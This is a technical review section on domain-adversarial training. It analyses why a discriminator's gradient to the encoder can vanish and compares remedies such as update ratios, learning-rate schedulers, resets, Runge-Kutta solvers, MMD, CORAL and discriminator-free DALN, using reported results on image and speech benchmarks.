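Franceschi and colleagues solve an equivalent equation in an appendix. After long training, $e^u$ is close to $\kappa t$, so the loss slope, $1/(1+e^u)$, falls like $1/(\kappa t)$. The logit slope grows in proportion to $u$, which is only about $\log(\kappa t)$. The product of the two slopes, which is the zero-sum gradient, therefore shrinks towards zero like $\log(\kappa t)/(\kappa t)$.

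The table compares this with other losses for the same discriminator, giving the size of the gradient on the target feature in units that depend only on the kernel. The least-squares discriminator minimises $\tfrac12(s-1)^2$ on the source feature and $\tfrac12(s+1)^2$ on the target feature, and the separate encoder loss is $s^2$.

| Training time $\kappa t$ | Cross-entropy, zero-sum | Cross-entropy, swapped labels | Least squares, zero-sum | Least squares, separate encoder loss | Linear, no constraint |
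|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.00005 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 4.5 | Below $10^{-40}$ | 2.0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 6.9 | Below $10^{-40}$ | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00092 | 9.2 | Below $10^{-40}$ | 2.0 | 10,000 |

The tangent kernel rules out the ripples of the earlier counterexample and ties the slope of the logit to the positions of the data, but it doesn't change the slope of the loss. Every loss in the table that keeps its gradient is either linear or gives the encoder a separate objective, and those are the kinds of loss that Franceschi and colleagues tested. Under gradient reversal, a wide discriminator that trains for long enough still passes almost no gradient to the encoder.

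Taking only a few discriminator steps per encoder update does not guarantee a short training time either. In the infinite-width experiments, the discriminator restarted from zero each time the points moved, because keeping track of all its earlier states would have taken too much computation. DANN's discriminator never restarts, so thousands of single steps add up to one long training run if the features hardly move.

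### Update ratios

How far the discriminator gets ahead depends on how fast the two networks learn. Return to the discriminator $\sigma(wz)$ with features at $+a$ and $-a$, and let everything move at once, as it does under gradient reversal. Let $r$ be the encoder's learning rate divided by the discriminator's. If the features are free parameters and $\lambda=1$, then in continuous time

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-r\,w\,\sigma(-wa),\qquad\frac{dw}{dt}=2a\,\sigma(-wa).$$

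The loss slope $\sigma(-wa)$ appears in both equations, so it slows the features and the discriminator by the same factor. Dividing one equation by the other removes it and shows that $rw^2+2a^2$ stays constant. Starting from $a=1$ and $w$ near 0, the features move towards each other until they meet, when $w$ has risen to $\sqrt{2/r}$. The discriminator is most confident before they meet, when its logit at the source feature peaks at about $0.71/\sqrt r$.

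| Discriminator's speed relative to the encoder's | Largest logit | Smallest loss slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 0.00085 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 0.0000000002 |

When the discriminator and encoder learn at equal speeds, the gradient never comes close to vanishing, even though the supports are disjoint until the features meet. When the discriminator is 1,000 times faster, the features still approach each other in theory, but so slowly that training would appear to have stopped. Taking several discriminator steps per encoder step has much the same effect as raising the discriminator's learning rate. The table does not give a safe ratio for a real network, because a deep discriminator can learn faster than a single weight and the task loss also affects the encoder.

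Cao and colleagues found a similar dependence in the update-ratio experiment described earlier, on networks that solve differential equations. For the Laplace equation, the error followed a U-shaped curve as the ratio varied, and was lowest at ten network updates per discriminator update. To explain the curve, they tracked the rate at which the discriminator's gradient would change the network's squared error. A negative rate means the update reduces the error.

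At 1,000 discriminator updates per network update, this rate collapsed to zero after roughly 200 steps, as the theory of vanishing gradients predicts. At 10 and 100 discriminator updates, it kept switching between positive and negative, so the discriminator alternately helped and harmed the network. With 1,000 network updates per discriminator update, the rate was almost always positive, because an outdated discriminator was pushing the network the wrong way. Overtraining the discriminator therefore made gradients erratic at ratios well below the one where they vanished. Each input to the discriminator was a single number, so these ratios may not carry over to features with hundreds of dimensions.

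Cao and colleagues' remedy, rollback, replaces the fixed ratio with a test. The algorithm trains the discriminator for up to a set number of steps and keeps the version whose gradient would reduce the error fastest. It then trains the network against that version and keeps the network state with the lowest error. For a GAN with the zero-sum log loss, rollback lowered the validation error on all five equations compared. On the Laplace equation, the error fell from $8.1\times10^{-6}$ to $2.4\times10^{-11}$. For a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, rollback increased the error on three of the five.

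The GAN results show that a zero-sum loss can work on nearly disjoint supports if something prevents the discriminator from overtraining. But rollback requires measuring the true error at each step, which is possible here because the correct value is zero at every point. Domain adaptation has no target labels, so it has no equivalent measure of success.

### The alignment weight

The alignment weight $\lambda$ also affects which network outpaces the other, but it cannot restore a gradient that is exactly zero. Rounding can produce an exact zero even when the true gradient is nonzero. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\sigma(s)$ rounds to 1 once the logit $s$ passes about 17, so a program that computes the loss slope on a source feature as $\sigma(s)-1$ gets exactly 0. In the two-point example with $w=20$, the source feature would receive no gradient at any $\lambda$, although the target feature would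 still receive a tiny one.

If the gradient is small but not zero, increasing $\lambda$ helps much less when $\lambda$ multiplies the domain loss, because the discriminator then trains faster too. In the wide-discriminator example at $\kappa t=1{,}000$, using $\lambda=1{,}000$ instead of 1 from the start would raise the encoder's gradient only from 0.0069 to 0.014, because the discriminator would have trained 1,000 times as far.

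A large weight is more useful for preventing a vanishing gradient than for fixing one. Inside the reversal layer, $\lambda$ multiplies the speed ratio $r$, so a higher weight from the start keeps the discriminator from getting far ahead. Introducing a huge weight after the gradient has vanished is risky because, as soon as the discriminator misclassifies one feature, that feature's loss slope returns to a normal size and the weight turns it into an enormous update.

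DANN's weight schedule, described earlier, raises $\lambda$ from zero towards 1, which is the opposite of what preventing a vanishing gradient would require. Its purpose is to protect the encoder from noise early in training, when the discriminator's slopes mostly reflect its random initial weights and the encoder has not yet learned features useful for the task. The schedule also cannot compensate for a vanishing gradient, because $\lambda$ only about doubles after the first tenth of training, while the gradient can fall by several orders of magnitude.

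The schedule may even contribute to the problem when $\lambda$ acts only in the reversal layer. In the first 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, the discriminator trains at full speed while the encoder's alignment weight averages 0.025. If the weight stayed at that level in the two-point example, with equal learning rates, the discriminator would effectively train 40 times faster than the encoder, and the loss slope would fall to about 0.01. Applying the schedule to the domain loss avoids this imbalance by slowing the discriminator as well.

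Another option is to let the weight adjust itself. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, train an image generator on an adversarial loss together with a second loss that discourages it from moving its input further than necessary. The size of the discriminator's gradient varied with the architecture, the initial weights and the strength of the gradient penalty, so no fixed balance between the losses worked across model sizes. They added a layer that, like gradient reversal, copies its input on the forward pass and changes only the backward pass. It replaces the adversarial gradient $g$ with

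$$\frac{g}{\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\overline{\|g\|^2}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and the bar denotes a running average over recent steps.

The same layer in DANN would keep the alignment gradient from fading relative to the task gradient. It could enlarge a uniformly tiny gradient to a normal size, but not one that is exactly zero, and it would amplify noise and rounding errors along with the signal. If a few features in a region of overlap had large gradients, those would dominate the running average, and the other features' gradients would stay small. Lin and colleagues' results do not test the layer on vanishing gradients like DANN's, because they use the same kind of paired loss as R3GAN, and the slope of that loss does not vanish.

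### Slowing or resetting the discriminator

Hazimeh and Ponomareva (2023), in *Mind the (optimality) Gap*, control the discriminator's speed through its loss. If the two distributions matched, an optimal discriminator would have a loss of $V^*=\log4$, about 1.39. Their scheduler keeps a running average $V$ of the actual loss and, at each batch, multiplies the discriminator's base learning rate by

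$$\begin{cases}\max\big(0.1^{(V^*-V)/(0.1V^*)},\;0.1\big)&\text{if }V<V^*,\\[4pt]\min\big(2^{(V-V^*)/(0.1V^*)},\;2\big)&\text{if }V\ge V^*.\end{cases}$$

The scheduler does not change the encoder's learning rate. It reduces the discriminator's learning rate to a tenth when the discriminator's loss falls to 1.25, which is 10% below the ideal. At that loss, the discriminator typically gives the correct domain a probability of only about 0.54, so the scheduler acts long before the gradient vanishes.

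But the learning rate never falls below a tenth of its base value, so with fixed features the gradient would still vanish, only in ten times as many steps. The scheduler helps more if the encoder moves the features in the meantime. In the two-point example, slowing the discriminator from 100 times the encoder's speed to 10 times raises the smallest loss slope from 0.00085 to 0.097.

Hazimeh and Ponomareva tested the scheduler on DANN with handwritten digits as the source and digits blended with photographs as the target. Since the best discriminator loss depends on $\lambda$, they also tuned $V^*$ between half of $\log4$ and $\log4$. After a search over 100 random settings, the scheduler improved mean accuracy by about 0.7%. Across 100 models trained from different initial weights, it reduced the interquartile range of the accuracies by about 40% and improved the worst accuracy by 3%. The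 scheduler therefore helped mainly by preventing bad runs, but the accuracies alone don't show whether those runs suffered from vanishing gradients, oscillation or something else.

The evidence from image generation is broader, covering more than 25,000 GANs. On face images, the scheduler reduced the average gap between a non-saturating GAN's discriminator loss and its ideal value from 0.51 to 0.24, and lowered the GAN's Fréchet inception distance from 16.5 to 15.0.

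In domain adaptation, the scheduler has the drawback of hiding a normal warning sign, a discriminator loss near zero. A loss near 1.39 may then mean only that the discriminator has been learning too slowly to separate the features. Hazimeh and Ponomareva acknowledge that a GAN with all its weights at zero also has no gap. To check alignment, an engineer would have to train a separate discriminator at full speed on the finished features.

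A cruder rule is to update the discriminator only while its accuracy is below a threshold, but accuracy is a poor guide to the gradient. In the two-point example, accuracy is 100% for any positive $w$, so this rule would freeze the discriminator at $w=0.01$, where the logit is almost flat, just as it would at $w=20$. The loss is a better signal because it also depends on the discriminator's confidence.

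Experience with such rules also transfers poorly from systems that use the discriminator's output as a reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model by reinforcement learning alongside a discriminator that separates human-written answers from generated ones. A correct answer receives a reward equal to the discriminator's probability that a human wrote it, and an incorrect one receives nothing. No gradient passes from the discriminator into the language model, so the slope of the logit has no effect. The language model learns from differences between the rewards of its answers. That signal could fade only if the discriminator gave all the correct answers nearly the same probability.

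Their experiments suggest that limiting a discriminator's input is another way to control it. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generated stories oscillated during training. Training was more stable when it was given short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

Resetting the discriminator, or reloading an earlier copy, reverses its overtraining. Lin and colleagues' method, the predecessor of *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, relied on such resets. For the wide discriminator under gradient reversal, a reset at $\kappa t=1{,}000$ would bring the gradient from 0.0069 back above 0.2 by $\kappa t=10$, counted from the reset. An earlier copy would also be less confident but would keep some of what it had learned, whereas a new discriminator's first gradients partly reflect its random initial weights. In either case,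 the encoder has to move the features while the gradient lasts, or the discriminator will become confident again.

### Runge-Kutta solvers

Acuna and colleagues keep DANN's losses but change how the gradients are used to update the networks. They treat the encoder, the task classifier and the discriminator as three players, each with its own loss. Let $\omega$ contain all the parameters, and let $v(\omega)$ contain the gradient of each player's loss with respect to that player's own parameters. With infinitely small steps, training would follow the curve $d\omega/dt=-v(\omega)$. Ordinary gradient descent approximates this curve with straight steps of length $\eta\,\|v(\omega)\|$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

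Near an equilibrium, the players' opposing goals can make the curve spiral inwards. Straight steps then tend to overshoot, and if they are too long, the parameters spiral outwards instead. Acuna and colleagues describe the motion by eigenvalues $a+ib$ of the linearised system, where a negative $a$ pulls the parameters inwards and $b$ makes them rotate. When rotation dominates, gradient descent is stable only if

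$$\eta<\frac{-2a}{b^2-a^2}.$$

In one of their toy games, $a=-3$ and $b$ is about 99, so this formula limits the learning rate to about 0.0006.

Their solution is to use Runge-Kutta methods, which are standard tools for solving differential equations. The simplest version computes the gradient at the current parameters, takes a trial step, computes the gradient again and moves along the average:

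$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(v(\omega)+v\big(\omega-\eta\,v(\omega)\big)\Big).$$

This follows the curve more closely and allows a higher learning rate without adding any settings to tune.

They tested the method on VisDA-2017, where the source images are renderings of 3D models and the target images are photographs. It raised DANN's accuracy from 71.7% with gradient descent and momentum to 73.8%, although the batch size also changed. It raised the accuracy of f-DAL, a more recent adversarial method, from 72.9% after 29,500 iterations to 76.4% after 10,500. But each Runge-Kutta iteration computes the gradient twice, so the number of gradient computations fell only from 29,500 to 21,000.

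These gains come from more stable training, and the theory behind them concerns rotation. A vanishing gradient is a different problem, because $v(\omega)$ is close to zero for both the discriminator and the encoder's alignment loss. A better solver only follows the same path more accurately. In the two-point example, the exact path keeps $rw^2+2a^2$ constant. If the discriminator learns 1,000 times faster than the encoder, a Runge-Kutta method will follow that path accurately, including the long stretch where the features barely move.

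## The case for aligning without a domain discriminator

A discriminator can become so accurate that its gradient no longer trains the encoder. Critics, swapped labels, noise and schedules all keep the discriminator and try to reduce this problem. Other methods remove it and measure the gap between the domains differently. Usman, Saenko and Kulis (2017), in *Stable Distribution Alignment Using the Dual of the Adversarial Distance*, argue that a major barrier to stable training is the min-max form itself, in which one player minimises what the other maximises. In their example, $xy$ is minimised over $x$ and maximised over $y$. The solution is at zero, but following the gradient moves the players in a circle around it.

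The most direct alternative to a domain discriminator is a fixed statistic computed from a batch of features, which the encoder minimises like any other loss.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar features are within each domain and between the domains. A function called a kernel measures the similarity of two features. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

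$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

which is 1 when the features coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $h$ sets how quickly it falls. With $a,a'$ for independent source features and $b,b'$ for independent target features,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p_S,p_T)=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

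MMD also has a definition that resembles a Wasserstein critic, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives. It is the largest possible difference between the average source score and the average target score, over all score functions with a norm of at most 1, where the kernel defines the norm. The best score has a known formula:

$$s^*(z)\propto\mathbb{E}[k(z,a)]-\mathbb{E}[k(z,b)].$$

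MMD's score has the same form as that of the infinitely wide critic in the previous section, but finding it requires no training. *Inductive Moment Matching* (2025) describes MMD's objective as stable for this reason. MMD has no inner network that can saturate and no update ratio to choose. The same paper acknowledges that an adversarial objective may give better results with the right optimiser and training scheme.

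MMD also works better with finite samples. Its standard estimate, which leaves out each feature's similarity to itself, equals the true value on average. It therefore averages zero for two samples from the same distribution, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence between such samples can be $\log 2$.

### Kernel width

A fixed statistic can still have a vanishing gradient. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $h$, the squared MMD between one source and one target feature a distance $\delta$ apart is $2-2e^{-\delta^2/2h^2}$. Like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it levels off near an upper bound when the features are far apart. The gradient on each feature has size $(2\delta/h^2)\,e^{-\delta^2/2h^2}$, which approaches zero as $\delta$ grows.

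| Distance between features | $h=0.5$ | $h=2$ | $h=10$ | Average of the three kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.050 | 0.0020 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.61 | 0.039 | 0.22 |
| 10 | $10^{-85}$ | 0.000019 | 0.12 | 0.040 |

With the narrow kernel, features 10 units apart have a gradient so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. This happens because the norm constraint implies that any permitted score satisfies $|s(a)-s(b)|\le\sqrt{2-2k(a,b)}$, which is never more than $\sqrt2$ for a Gaussian kernel. Once two features are several widths apart, the difference in their scores is already close to this limit, and moving them slightly closer barely changes it. A Lipschitz constraint instead lets the difference grow with the distance.

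Galashov, de Bortoli and Gretton (2024), in *Deep MMD Gradient Flow without adversarial training*, calculate the width that gives the strongest gradient between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. For a Gaussian kernel divided by $h^d$, it is

$$h^*=\sqrt{\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\delta^2}{d+2}-2\sigma^2\right)},$$

where $\delta$ is now the distance between the centres. In one dimension with $\sigma=0.5$, the best width is 0.91 for centres at $\pm1$ and 2.2 for centres at $\pm2$. No single width is best throughout training, because the distance changes as the encoder learns. Instance noise has the same difficulty.

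A very wide kernel doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the encoder almost no information beyond the difference between the two means. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that, in one dimension, $h^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$ approaches the square of that difference as $h$ grows. *E-ROBOT* (2025) illustrates both extremes by moving points along the MMD gradient towards a two-dimensional shape. Distant points stalled with a narrow Gaussian kernel and moved with a wider one, but they did not fully reproduce the shape. The paper favors the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|a-b\|/h}$, whose gradient fades more slowly. For features 10 units apart and $h=2$, that gradient is 0.0067, about 360 times the Gaussian one.

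Engineers usually set the kernel width from the data. *Improve SGD Training via Aligning Mini-batches* (2020) uses a running median of the squared distances between features, so the width adjusts as the features move. This can work well when the domains are far apart. If a batch contains two tight clusters of equal size, one for each domain, slightly more than half of all pairs combine a source and a target feature, so the median reflects the distance between the domains. But an example far from all the others still receives little gradient, so the paper mixes kernels of several widths.

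Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, apply such a mixture to domain adaptation. The kernel widths range from a sixteenth of the median-based value to 16 times that value. They align three layers of an image classifier and test it on the six pairs of domains in Office-31. Average accuracy was 70.1% without adaptation, 71.5% with one kernel and 72.9% with the mixture. For adaptation from Amazon product images to webcam images, the mixture raised accuracy from 63.3% to 68.5%.

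The method behind that gain still includes a small adversary. Long and colleagues choose the kernel weights that make the domains easiest to tell apart, and acknowledge that their objective is "essentially a minimax problem". There are only a few dozen of these weights, and a standard solver can find the best ones. MMD GANs put a trained neural network in front of the kernel because fixed kernels work poorly on raw images, and this network is again a discriminator. Galashov and colleagues avoid adversarial training by training their network to separate clean images from images with known amounts of added noise.

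Another option is to start with a wide kernel and narrow it gradually. Kang, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Flow Perspective on Minimum MMD Estimation*, note that gradient descent on MMD with a fixed kernel can fail to reach the target distribution even after infinitely many steps. They prove convergence for a shrinking width if the squared gradient, multiplied by a factor that grows with the current width, stays above a fixed multiple of the remaining squared MMD. This condition largely assumes that the gradient does not vanish too early, and it can be checked only along the path that training takes.

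### Covariance matching

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, use it as a loss for training neural networks:

$$L_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|\Sigma_S-\Sigma_T\|_F^2.$$

Here $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, $d$ is the number of features, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The gradient on a source feature vector $z$ is

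$$\frac{1}{d^2(n_S-1)}\,(\Sigma_S-\Sigma_T)(z-\bar z_S),$$

where $n_S$ is the number of source examples in the batch and $\bar z_S$ is their mean. This gradient grows with the difference between the covariances, so it cannot saturate as a confident discriminator does.

The CORAL loss does not depend on the means, so it is exactly zero for two normal distributions with the same variance centred at $+1$ and $-1$, and moving them further apart does not change it. Shrinking the features also reduces the CORAL loss more than it reduces the Wasserstein distance. Dividing every feature by 10 divides the CORAL loss by 10,000. Sun and Saenko rely on the task loss to prevent a complete collapse.

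On Office-31, CORAL raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%, while a multi-kernel MMD loss on the same layer reached 71.3%. In training from Amazon to webcam images, the covariance distance was at least 100 times larger without the CORAL loss than with it, so the loss did restrain the encoder. The CORAL paper also describes the method as much simpler to optimise than gradient reversal, but its results table does not include gradient reversal.

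### Turning the maximisation into a minimisation

Usman and colleagues keep the cross-entropy loss and remove only the inner maximisation. Their discriminator has a linear logit with weight vector $w$ and a penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|w\|^2$. Instead of searching for $w$, they give each example $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big\|\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i z_i-\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_j z_j\Big\|^2+\sum_i\big[\alpha_i\log\alpha_i+(1-\alpha_i)\log(1-\alpha_i)\big],$$

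with the same total weight for each domain. The minimum equals the best value that the penalised discriminator could achieve. The encoder and the example weights now lower the same function, so they no longer work against each other. If all the weights are equal, the expression reduces to a squared MMD with a linear kernel, apart from constants. On two synthetic clouds of points, the min-max version oscillated while the new version settled on a stable alignment.

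This removes the oscillation but leaves the vanishing gradient. At the minimum, $\alpha_i$ is the probability the discriminator would assign to the wrong domain, which is the size of the loss slope. If the domains are easy to separate, the weights $\alpha_i$ are tiny, and the encoder receives the same small gradient as it would from the optimal discriminator. Only the penalty on $w$ stops that gradient from reaching zero.

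### Reusing the task classifier

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing the Task-specific Classifier as a Discriminator*, remove the separate discriminator but keep adversarial training. A classifier trained on source labels tends to make confident predictions on source examples and less confident ones on target examples, so their discriminator-free adversarial learning network (DALN) also uses the classifier as the adversary.

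For a batch of $B$ examples and $K$ classes, the predicted probabilities form a matrix $P$ with one row per example. Its nuclear norm, $\|P\|_*$, is the sum of its singular values. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Discriminability and Diversity*, show that a large nuclear norm requires predictions that are both confident and spread over many classes. Its maximum is $\sqrt{B\min(B,K)}$. Each training step of DALN proceeds as follows:

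1. Pass a source batch and a target batch of equal size through the encoder and classifier to get the prediction matrices $P_S$ and $P_T$.
2. Compute the task loss from the source labels.
3. Compute the nuclear-norm discrepancy, $(\|P_S\|_*-\|P_T\|_*)/B$.
4. Update the classifier to reduce the task loss and increase the discrepancy.
5. Update the encoder to reduce both.

As in DANN, a gradient reversal layer combines the last two steps, but here it acts only on the discrepancy.

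Take a batch of two pictures, a chair and a bicycle. If the classifier gives them probabilities $x$ and $y$ of being a chair, Cui and colleagues' formula for the nuclear norm is

$$\|P\|_*=\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2+y^2+(1-y)^2+2|x-y|}.$$

Suppose the source predictions are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a norm of 1.8. The table shows the discrepancy for four sets of target predictions.

| Target chair, $x$ | Target bicycle, $y$ | Nuclear norm | Discrepancy |
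|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0 |

In the second row, the classifier is confident but calls both pictures chairs. The discrepancy stays high, whereas an objective that only rewarded confidence would score these predictions well. In the last row, both predictions are wrong, yet the discrepancy is zero. The discrepancy compares how confident and varied the predictions are in each domain, so it can fall to zero while the features are still apart or the classes are swapped.

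In the same example, the encoder's gradient shrinks toward zero as the target predictions become confident, whether or not they are correct. Let the predictions be $p$ and $1-p$, with $p$ above 0.5. The norm is then $2p$, and the discrepancy falls at a constant rate as $p$ rises. But the classifier computes $p$ from a logit, and the slope of the discrepancy with respect to that logit has size $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at $p=0.6$, 0.0099 at $p=0.99$ and 0.0001 at $p=0.9999$.

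A classifier that is winning the adversarial game instead pushes the target predictions towards 0.5, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. This is DALN's main protection against DANN's vanishing gradient. It is imperfect because the nuclear norm has a kink where the two predictions are equal, so the gradient's direction can change abruptly there.

Removing the domain discriminator eliminates a separate network and its domain labels, but training is still adversarial. The classifier and encoder have opposing objectives, the alignment weight $\lambda$ still matters, and Chen and colleagues set the classifier's learning rate to 10 times the encoder's. The classifier now serves as the adversary and must also classify the source examples correctly. Chen and colleagues argue that it satisfies a Lipschitz constraint without clipping or a gradient penalty, because the slope of the final probability function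 is at most 1 and weight decay restrains the layer before it. However, weight decay discourages large weights without setting a fixed limit, and a limit on steepness cannot stop a gradient from becoming too small.

### Accuracy on images

The table shows the average target accuracy that Chen and colleagues report. "Target norm only" is Cui and colleagues' method, which trains both the encoder and the classifier to increase $\|P_T\|_*$ and so has no adversary.

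| Dataset | No adaptation | DANN | DANN plus discrepancy | Target norm only | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 46.1% | 57.6% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 71.8% |
| Office-31 | 76.1% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| VisDA-2017 | 52.4% | 57.4% | 80.0% | 70.4% | 80.6% |

DALN is well ahead of DANN on every dataset. On VisDA-2017, however, adding the discrepancy to DANN while keeping its discriminator gives almost the same accuracy as DALN, so most of the gain there comes from the new loss rather than from removing the discriminator. DALN also beats the method with no adversary by 3 to 10 points, which makes it hard to argue that the min-max form is the main problem. DANN's 57.4% on VisDA-2017 is low compared with the 71.7% that Acuna and colleagues obtained, although their training setup may differ.

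*Domain Adaptation for Multi-label Image Classification* (2025) also found that reusing the classifier worked better than a conventional discriminator on images with several labels each. Chen and colleagues report that DALN's accuracy always peaks early in training and then slowly declines, which is a practical drawback because an engineer without target labels cannot tell when to stop.

### Results on speech

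Kaloga and Kodrasi tested DALN on two speech tasks, recognising the speaker's emotion and detecting Parkinson's disease. They passed each recording through a large, frozen pretrained speech model and averaged its output over time. Adaptation changed only a small network on top and a linear classifier. They compared DALN with DANN and with CDAN, the conditional domain-adversarial network, whose discriminator also uses the task classifier's predictions.

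The English emotion tests used three datasets, each adapted to the other two. The tests across languages used one dataset each in English, French, Italian and German, which gives 12 pairs. The noise tests used each dataset with four kinds of background noise added at five levels. Test speakers never appeared in training, and each experiment ran with three random seeds.

The table gives the average change relative to an unadapted classifier, in percentage points. The emotion results use unweighted average recall, which is the share of each emotion's recordings that the classifier recognises, averaged over the emotions. The Parkinson's disease results use accuracy per speaker.

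| Test | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, between English datasets | $-0.1$ | $+2.1$ | $+7.3$ |
| Emotion, across languages | $-8.2$ | $-0.2$ | $+5.0$ |
| Emotion, added noise | $-1.2$ | $+2.0$ | $+4.0$ |
| Parkinson's disease, added noise | $+10.2$ | $+10.7$ | $+14.6$ |

DALN had the best average in all four tests and beat CDAN and DANN on every English pair. Across languages, it improved on the unadapted classifier for eight of the 12 pairs, compared with five for CDAN and two for DANN, but it lowered recall by 7.9 points from English to Italian. Its lead over DANN was statistically significant in every test except emotion with added noise. Kaloga and Kodrasi call these significance tests exploratory because many source-target pairs share a dataset or speakers and are therefore not independent.

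The study cites vanishing gradients as a reason to drop the discriminator, but it reports neither the encoder's gradient nor the discriminator's loss. If DANN's alignment gradient had vanished from the start, DANN would have performed about as well as the unadapted classifier. Instead, its recall fell by 25.6 points from French to German, which suggests that in this case the discriminator passed a substantial and harmful gradient for at least part of training.

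Kaloga and Kodrasi chose all settings on source validation data. This is realistic, but source accuracy gives little indication of which setting aligns the domains best. They searched alignment weights from 0.1 to 2 for DALN and CDAN, but for DANN they searched only how quickly the weight rises. A poor setting could therefore account for some of DANN's losses. They included no MMD or CORAL baseline, so the comparison cannot show whether speech adaptation needs an adversary.

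## Whether the encoder's gradient vanishes in practice

The theory proves that a vanishing gradient can stop alignment, but not that it causes the failures seen on real data. Usually the only evidence of a failed run is low accuracy on the target domain, which could also result from an oscillating gradient, a badly chosen setting, or target features aligned with the wrong class. Several papers attribute failures to a vanishing gradient without measuring it. In several measurements on real data, the encoder was fooling the discriminator, the opposite of what the theory requires.

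### Diagnoses without measurements

In speech emotion recognition, Kaloga and Kodrasi state that DANN has had trouble converging, and that methods with a discriminator suffer from vanishing gradients once the domains are easy to separate. Their only source for this is Shen and colleagues, who ran no experiments on speech and based their argument on Wasserstein GAN theory and a calculation with two normal distributions. When Shen and colleagues tested real data, DANN beat the unadapted classifier on 23 of 24 domain pairs, some of reviews and others of images (counting only the deep network features for images). They searched for the best settings, which favors DANN somewhat, but an encoder with no alignment gradient should have won only about as often as it lost.

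Abdelwahab and Busso (2018), in *Domain Adversarial for Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, trained DANN on recordings of actors and tested it on podcasts. They report that it "failed to converge for certain parameters", which they call common in minimax problems, but they give neither the encoder's gradient nor the discriminator's loss. With suitable settings, agreement between predicted and actual ratings was 22.8% higher for arousal, 33.4% higher for valence and 15.5% higher for dominance than with a network trained only on the source. Two-dimensional plots of the features show the domains almost completely mixed with DANN and partly separate without it, so the encoder evidently received a usable gradient in those runs.

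Gideon, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Barking up the Right Tree*, had trouble getting DANN to converge in preliminary experiments on emotional speech. They suggest that training an encoder to "unlearn" the domain may produce "an unclear gradient", which concerns the gradient's direction rather than its size. They report that their own method, which uses a Wasserstein critic with clipped weights and five critic updates per encoder update, always converged. Because it changes the loss, the constraint and the schedule together, we can't tell from its success what went wrong with DANN.

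The same diagnosis appears outside speech. Cai and colleagues state that a vanishing gradient makes adversarial adaptation unstable and sensitive to its initial weights, and they support this with the manifold argument from GAN theory. In *Semi-Supervised Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) describe fluctuating losses and very difficult training in a variant of ADDA. They train the target encoder with swapped labels, which keep the loss slope large when the discriminator separates the domains well, so the usual explanation for a vanishing gradient cannot account for their difficulties.

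Kaloga and Kodrasi's own results suggest that the encoder did receive a signal, and not only on the French-to-German pair discussed earlier. DANN changed recall by more than five percentage points, up or down, on ten of the 12 language pairs. The gradient could still have vanished later in training.

### Losses, accuracies and gradients from real runs

A loss curve contains most of the information needed to check the loss slope. If the discriminator gives the correct domain a probability of $q$, the loss on that example is $\ell=-\log q$, and the loss slope has size

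$$|d-y|=1-q=1-e^{-\ell}.$$

The loss slope is about 0.01 at a loss of 0.01 and about 0.5 at a loss of 0.7. If the average loss is close to zero, the average loss slope must be too. Accuracy gives a lower bound on the average slope. Each misclassified example has a loss slope of at least 0.5, so a discriminator with 50% accuracy has an average loss slope of at least 0.25.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Approaches for Chessboard Recognition* (2024) plots the discriminator's loss in a DANN. After the first few iterations, the loss oscillated and gradually rose to about 0.7. This is close to $\log 2$, the average loss per example when the discriminator gives both domains a probability of 0.5. The loss summed over both domains, as defined at the start, would be 1.39. The rise suggests that the encoder was successfully working against the discriminator, which is evidence against a vanishing gradient.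 The paper also concludes that the encoder "nearly reached its full domain-invariance potential", but the loss cannot establish this because a weak discriminator can have the same loss.

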